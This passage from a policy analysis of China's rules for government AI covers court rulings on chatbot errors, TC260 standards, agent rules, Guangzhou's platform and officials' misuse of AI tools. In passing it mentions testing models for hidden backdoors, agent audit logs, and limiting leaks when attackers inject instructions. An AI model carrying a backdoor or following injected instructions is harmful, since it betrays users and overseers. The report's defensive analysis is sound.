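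Monitoring and user feedback come last, and they work poorly here because people who wrongly believe they don't qualify have no reason to complain. An assistant in Shanghai's Baoshan district had handled 35,000 exchanges by November 2025 with 90% accuracy, according to CAICT. If that rate held throughout, about 3,500 of the answers were wrong.

It is unclear who is responsible to the person affected if every check fails. The nearest court rulings concern private companies. In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim against a developer whose chatbot had given a wrong campus address and "promised" 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reported that the judgment is final and that Chinese courts now base liability for generative AI on fault. The court found no fault because the law set no clear duty to check ordinary facts, the technology could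 not guarantee accuracy and the company had warned its users.

A court in Nanjing ruled the other way, ordering the operator of a search platform to apologise in writing after the platform's AI answer said that a man had gone to prison for causing an explosion. Workers' Daily (2026), in *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造*, attributed the difference to how far each provider controlled and processed the information. The Nanjing judges regarded the platform as the producer and publisher of its answer, with a higher duty to check it.

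An agency that displayed a warning could rely on the Hangzhou ruling. But its position would be weaker than a general chatbot company's, because it holds the correct rule and residents have good reason to trust what it says about its own benefits. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Legal Daily (2026) that a platform cannot blame hallucination if it neglected its duty of care or led users to rely on it unreasonably. Leaving an outdated document in the knowledge base looks like neglect by the agency.

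The woman's position would be clearer if she had applied and an official had refused her on the model's advice. She could challenge that refusal as an administrative decision, and under the State Compensation Law the agency owes compensation when it unlawfully harms someone in exercising its powers. A chatbot's general advice is less certain to count as exercising those powers. In either case, she would probably have to claim against the agency, which could then claim against the supplier under their contract. Who is responsible inside the agency depends on local rules. Futian's officials have said that the guardian answers for a digital employee's mistakes, while the national guidelines leave each department to decide.

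## How the guidelines have been carried out since October 2025

Central bodies have added more detailed rules on testing, AI agents and record-keeping, though the strictest is a draft. Guangdong province and its capital, Guangzhou, have opened shared platforms of the kind the guidelines call for. The Chinese press has reported cases of officials typing secrets into public apps and submitting AI-written reports with invented facts.

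### What central bodies have issued

| Date | Text | Status | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2025 | Security specification for government large models | Issued | Government |
| January 2026 | General guide on the security of AI applications | Draft for comment | All sectors |
| May 2026 | Opinions on AI agents | Issued | All sectors |
| 26 June 2026 | Mandatory standard for government apps | Draft; comments closed 25 August 2026 | Government mobile apps |
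| 14 September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Released | All sectors |

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, wrote the first text, which came out a month before the guidelines. Bird & Bird listed it under legislation, which overstates its force, because a standards committee cannot make law.

Testing companies already use the specification to sell their services. Yongxin Zhicheng, a security company, says it checked one province's assistant against the specification before the assistant launched in 2025. Its promotional article on the news site Huanqiu, *政务大模型安全测评* (2026), describes testing the application and the model, using one model to test another. The company reports finding "several" risks and adding safeguards against inaccurate answers and output that exceeded the user's permissions. It does not name the province or publish the results. The article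 also cites the guidelines' clause on testing before launch as a reason to hire a tester, although the guidelines do not require outside testing.

### The draft guide on AI applications

TC260's January 2026 draft, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, covers an application from planning to retirement. An organisation would first identify the risks and place the application on one of five levels, from low to "especially major". It would then assess the security maturity of the builder and the operator. Neither could score below the application's risk level, so a builder at level two could not build a level-three application unless it improved. The draft leaves the definition of the levels to a separate national standard and does not place any government use on the scale.

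Each application would have a "first responsible person" for security. The organisation would also keep records of important choices, such as the model, data sources and deployment method, so that investigators could trace a serious incident to a decision. This goes further than the guidelines, which tell departments to assign duties but do not call for one person to be in charge.

Under the draft, humans keep final control, and planners should provide for one-click takeover, a return to an earlier version and emergency shutdown. These measures help when a system visibly goes wrong, but not when it makes a factual error that nobody notices.

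For systems involved in major decisions, testers would check whether people can understand the result, whether it holds up when someone tampers with the input, and whether the model contains a hidden backdoor. They would repeat the security tests every year and when monitoring showed a small change in risk.

TC260 plans further guides for particular sectors. Its AI working group met in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. *六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), a news digest on Sina, reported that safety standards for six fields would soon open for public comment. Government is probably one of the six, since the digest's keywords include government and education.

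The committee has also updated its AI Safety Governance Framework, which the January draft uses to identify risks. Version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, revises the risk categories and countermeasures, according to Xinhuanet's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The draft refers to version 2.0, so TC260 will have to revise at least that part.

### Rules for AI agents

The guidelines encourage experiments with AI agents but give no separate rules for them. An agent needs stricter controls than a chatbot because it can act on a mistake, for instance by submitting a form with the wrong date.

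In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the NDRC and the industry ministry jointly issued opinions on agents. The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), published on 8 May, explains that agents are highly autonomous and have broad permissions, and that the regulator was worried about leaks of private information, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The opinions' aims include improving governance capacity and keeping agents "safe and controllable" from development to use. These aims are too general for a government office to work out from them which decisions an agent may take alone.

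The draft standard for government apps, which the CAC published on 26 June 2026, is much more concrete. Yuan described it in Southern Metropolis Daily (*如何接入AI服务有规定！政务App强制国标征求意见*, 2026). The project dates from December 2024, before the rush to adopt DeepSeek, and is partly a measure against "formalism at the fingertips". The draft would bar government apps from including check-ins, points rankings or counts of time spent online, except for special purposes such as security and emergencies.

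An app with an AI service would have to keep a full record of what users enter, how the model responds and when a person intervenes. If the service is an agent, the record would also have to cover its decision path, the tools it calls and the data it opens. The stated purpose is to make the whole process auditable and to establish who is responsible.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent in a city's app to renew her food licence, and the agent submits the wrong address. The log would show whether she mistyped it, the agent found it in an old database, or an official changed it afterwards. The log's record of tool calls and data is probably more useful for this than its record of the decision path, since a model's written explanation may not match how it reached its answer.

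AI services in these apps could also call only approved external interfaces. An agent could not, for example, send the shop owner's details to a company's unapproved translation service, even if the service would be useful. This rule would limit leaks even if an attacker gave the agent malicious instructions.

If the CAC adopts the standard, agencies will have to follow it, whereas they do not have to follow the guidelines or TC260's guide. But the standard covers mobile apps, so it does not seem to apply to a drafting tool on an official's desktop.

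### Wanqing and Suizhizheng

Guangdong's provincial platform, Wanqing (湾擎), had begun trial operation by 17 June 2026. In an announcement on Southcn.com (2026), the province's data agency called it the country's first provincial "intelligent hub" for government. In August the province released its main application for public employees, a set of AI tools. People's Daily (2026) described the release as a move from systems that chat to systems that get work done.

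Guangzhou launched its own hub, Suizhizheng (穗智政), on 4 July 2026, building it on a shared set of models the city had opened the year before. According to Fang's report in Southern Metropolis Daily, *将建50个政务智能体！广州“AI+政务”穗智政来了* (2026), the hub connects upward to Wanqing, lets city departments build agents for their own work, and lets districts reuse its functions while running their own systems within a common framework.

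This largely fits the guidelines' rule that lower levels of government should share the models of higher ones. It also shows that they can do so without a single system for the whole province. Guangzhou keeps its own models and documents, and a district can adapt what it gets from the city. This may reduce the poor fit that CAICT found in systems built by provinces.

At launch the hub had 28 agents and brought together 55 uses from 27 units. Fifteen of the agents do general work for any department, such as office tasks and data management, and the city offers them in an "agent supermarket". The other 13 serve 11 departments with specialised work in areas including employment, planning and market regulation. The city planned to reach 50 agents and 100 uses by the end of 2026.

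Guangzhou also allocates computing power by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes. The city could use tokens as the unit for payment by use, which the guidelines propose but do not define. Fang does not report that the city pays suppliers this way.

### Guangzhou's results

The city reports that its employment agent cut the time to produce an arbitration document from one day to 30 minutes, and that its property agent cut review times by 30%. It says another agent reduced departments' work on cataloguing data by more than 90%. It also reports that call-answering efficiency on the 12345 hotline rose by 17%, and that the hotline's rates of connection and first-time resolution both exceeded 96%.

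All these figures come from the city. Fang's article, which credits a contributor from the city's publicity team, does not explain how they were measured. The arbitration figure is impressive if the 30 minutes include an arbitrator's review of the evidence and the draft, but much less so if they cover only drafting. The hotline figures come without earlier rates for comparison. The city published no error rates or costs for any of the agents, so the figures are at most evidence of faster work.

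The office assistant covers 26,000 public employees, but that figure does not measure how much they use it. The assistant has passed 5 billion "token calls". If that means 5 billion tokens, the average is about 190,000 per employee. An exchange that includes passages from documents can easily take 3,000 tokens. At that rate, each employee would have had roughly 64 exchanges on average, over a period the city did not specify. Some staff may use the assistant every day while many others hardly use it.

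At the launch, Guangzhou also signed a deal for a server factory worth 4 billion yuan with Baixin, a company that plans to work with Huawei's chips. It signed a separate agreement with Huawei. The city therefore had an industrial as well as an administrative reason to present its platform as a success.

### Other provinces and cities

Heilongjiang's plan for 2026 to 2030 includes continued development of its provincial model, Longzheng Zhishu (龙政智数). Hong, the Party school academic, wants the province to build the platform, cities to promote uses for it and the lowest levels of government to use the tools. He also cites a pilot in Harbin New Area, where the system reminds people before a licence expires and lets them renew it with one click.

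Shenzhen has continued to publish lists of the AI uses its departments want. The first of three lists planned for 2026 contains 15 uses, Fan (2026) reported in *深圳发布15个政务领域人工智能应用场景* for the Shenzhen Special Zone Daily. One is a voice assistant that would answer ordinary questions at any hour and pass complex ones to staff. Passing questions to staff is a better safeguard for a public service than an on-screen warning, provided the assistant correctly identifies the complex ones.

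Two other entries are near the limits of what the guidelines cover. Longgang district is introducing robot dogs to patrol, make deliveries and escort confidential documents, an adventurous use of the embodied AI that the guidelines encourage. The traffic police are using a model to assess the risks posed by electric bicycles and to profile riders, companies, roads and areas. The police present this as road safety, but profiling riders is closer to monitoring individuals than the national list's example of inspecting bridges and pipes is.

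Putuo, a county-level district of Shanghai, shows how unclear the rule on sharing can be. Its tender for a government model platform covers a gateway to models, tools for building applications, and general-purpose agents, all for the district's own departments. A district platform would keep each bureau from buying its own, but if all 16 of Shanghai's districts did the same, the city would have 16 similar platforms. The guidelines discourage counties from building and deploying their own models, so whether the platform follows them depends largely on whether its gateway mainly connects to the city's models or to Putuo's own.

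### Reports of misuse

In September 2026 many Chinese outlets repeated a story about an official whose AI tool had invented evidence. The Paper (2026) named the source as *Lianzheng Liaowang* (廉政瞭望), a magazine on clean government, and Qilu Evening News had carried the report by 8 September. The magazine's article, reposted on Sina on 12 September, contains several cases, which differ in date and in the kind of tool involved:

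| Case | When | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song, a county official, asked for four local examples | Undated | Unnamed AI tool | He found the errors before submitting the report |
| Li entered parts of a classified plan | Undated | Writing app on a phone | Li's employer imposed discipline |
| A village official in Cili county, Hunan, posted a notice | May 2025 | Unnamed AI tool | The township opened a disciplinary case |
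| Wang, a state employee, analysed an internal file | Undated | Open-source tool, used without approval | Intruders downloaded sensitive material |
| Units in Henan submitted reports with invented cases and data | July 2026 | Unnamed AI tools | The recipient criticised them in a circular |

Song needed the examples for a report on problems in a local industry, which his superiors wanted as a basis for new rules. Two were old stories from a neighbouring county that the tool had wrongly linked to local companies. The tool had made up the others, and the business register had no record of the companies. Song spent an evening rewriting the report from meeting records and enforcement files, so the tool probably took more of his time than it saved.

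Li's employer disciplined Li for downloading a public AI app and typing in sensitive parts of a classified plan. The secrecy rules already forbade this before the guidelines repeated them. The headline on the Sina repost describes the offence only as writing a plan with AI. The magazine does not name the employer or cite an official notice.

The Cili notice, issued five months before the guidelines, concerned online discussion of an algal bloom. It threatened to trace widely read comments and to detain people in serious cases. These threats had no basis in law, and they alarmed the villagers who received the notice on WeChat. The Henan case is the only one in the table that clearly came after the guidelines, but the recipient was the provincial branch of the China Democratic League, a minor political party that collects reports on public concerns to inform policy.

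The magazine also describes village officials who used AI to simplify a policy document and sent the summary to residents without correcting its errors. The summary left out conditions for a subsidy and gave the wrong deadline, so some people made a wasted trip or missed the chance to apply.

None of the cases in the table clearly involves an approved government system, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of platforms like Suizhizheng. They do show the risk of leaving staff without a convenient approved tool, since staff can install a phone app in a minute. A secure shared model would have helped with Wang's internal file, and might have helped Li if it ran on a classified network. But it could still have invented Song's companies unless it was able to search the business register.

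Song thinks the lowest levels of government are the most exposed, because inspectors look more closely at documents from provinces and cities. Officials also told the magazine that some places had made the rate of AI use a target in staff appraisals. Such targets invite digital formalism, because an official with a quota will use the model whether or not it helps. The draft app standard would ban rankings and counts of time online, but appraisers could still count documents written with AI.

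Pressure of this kind may also explain some of the cases in which offices used AI to invent figures for completed services. Quzhou Daily's *警惕患上“AI依赖症”* (2026) asked whether the appraisal system had encouraged this. Newspapers were still publishing complaints on 18 November 2026, when a Sichuan Daily commentary argued against relying on AI as a ghostwriter. In it, an official described reports of several thousand words that were produced in moments but lacked something of value.

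### The planned AI law

The October 2025 text appears to be the current version of the guidelines. CSET described the text as the ground rules for government use of AI when it published its translation in July 2026.

A national AI law could eventually give some of these rules more force. On 1 August 2026, CCTV News reported that the NDRC had promised at a recent press conference to speed up work on such a law. The promise was one item in a list that also covered research, data sharing and risk monitoring. In its summary, CCTV did not give a date for a draft or say whether the law would apply to government departments.
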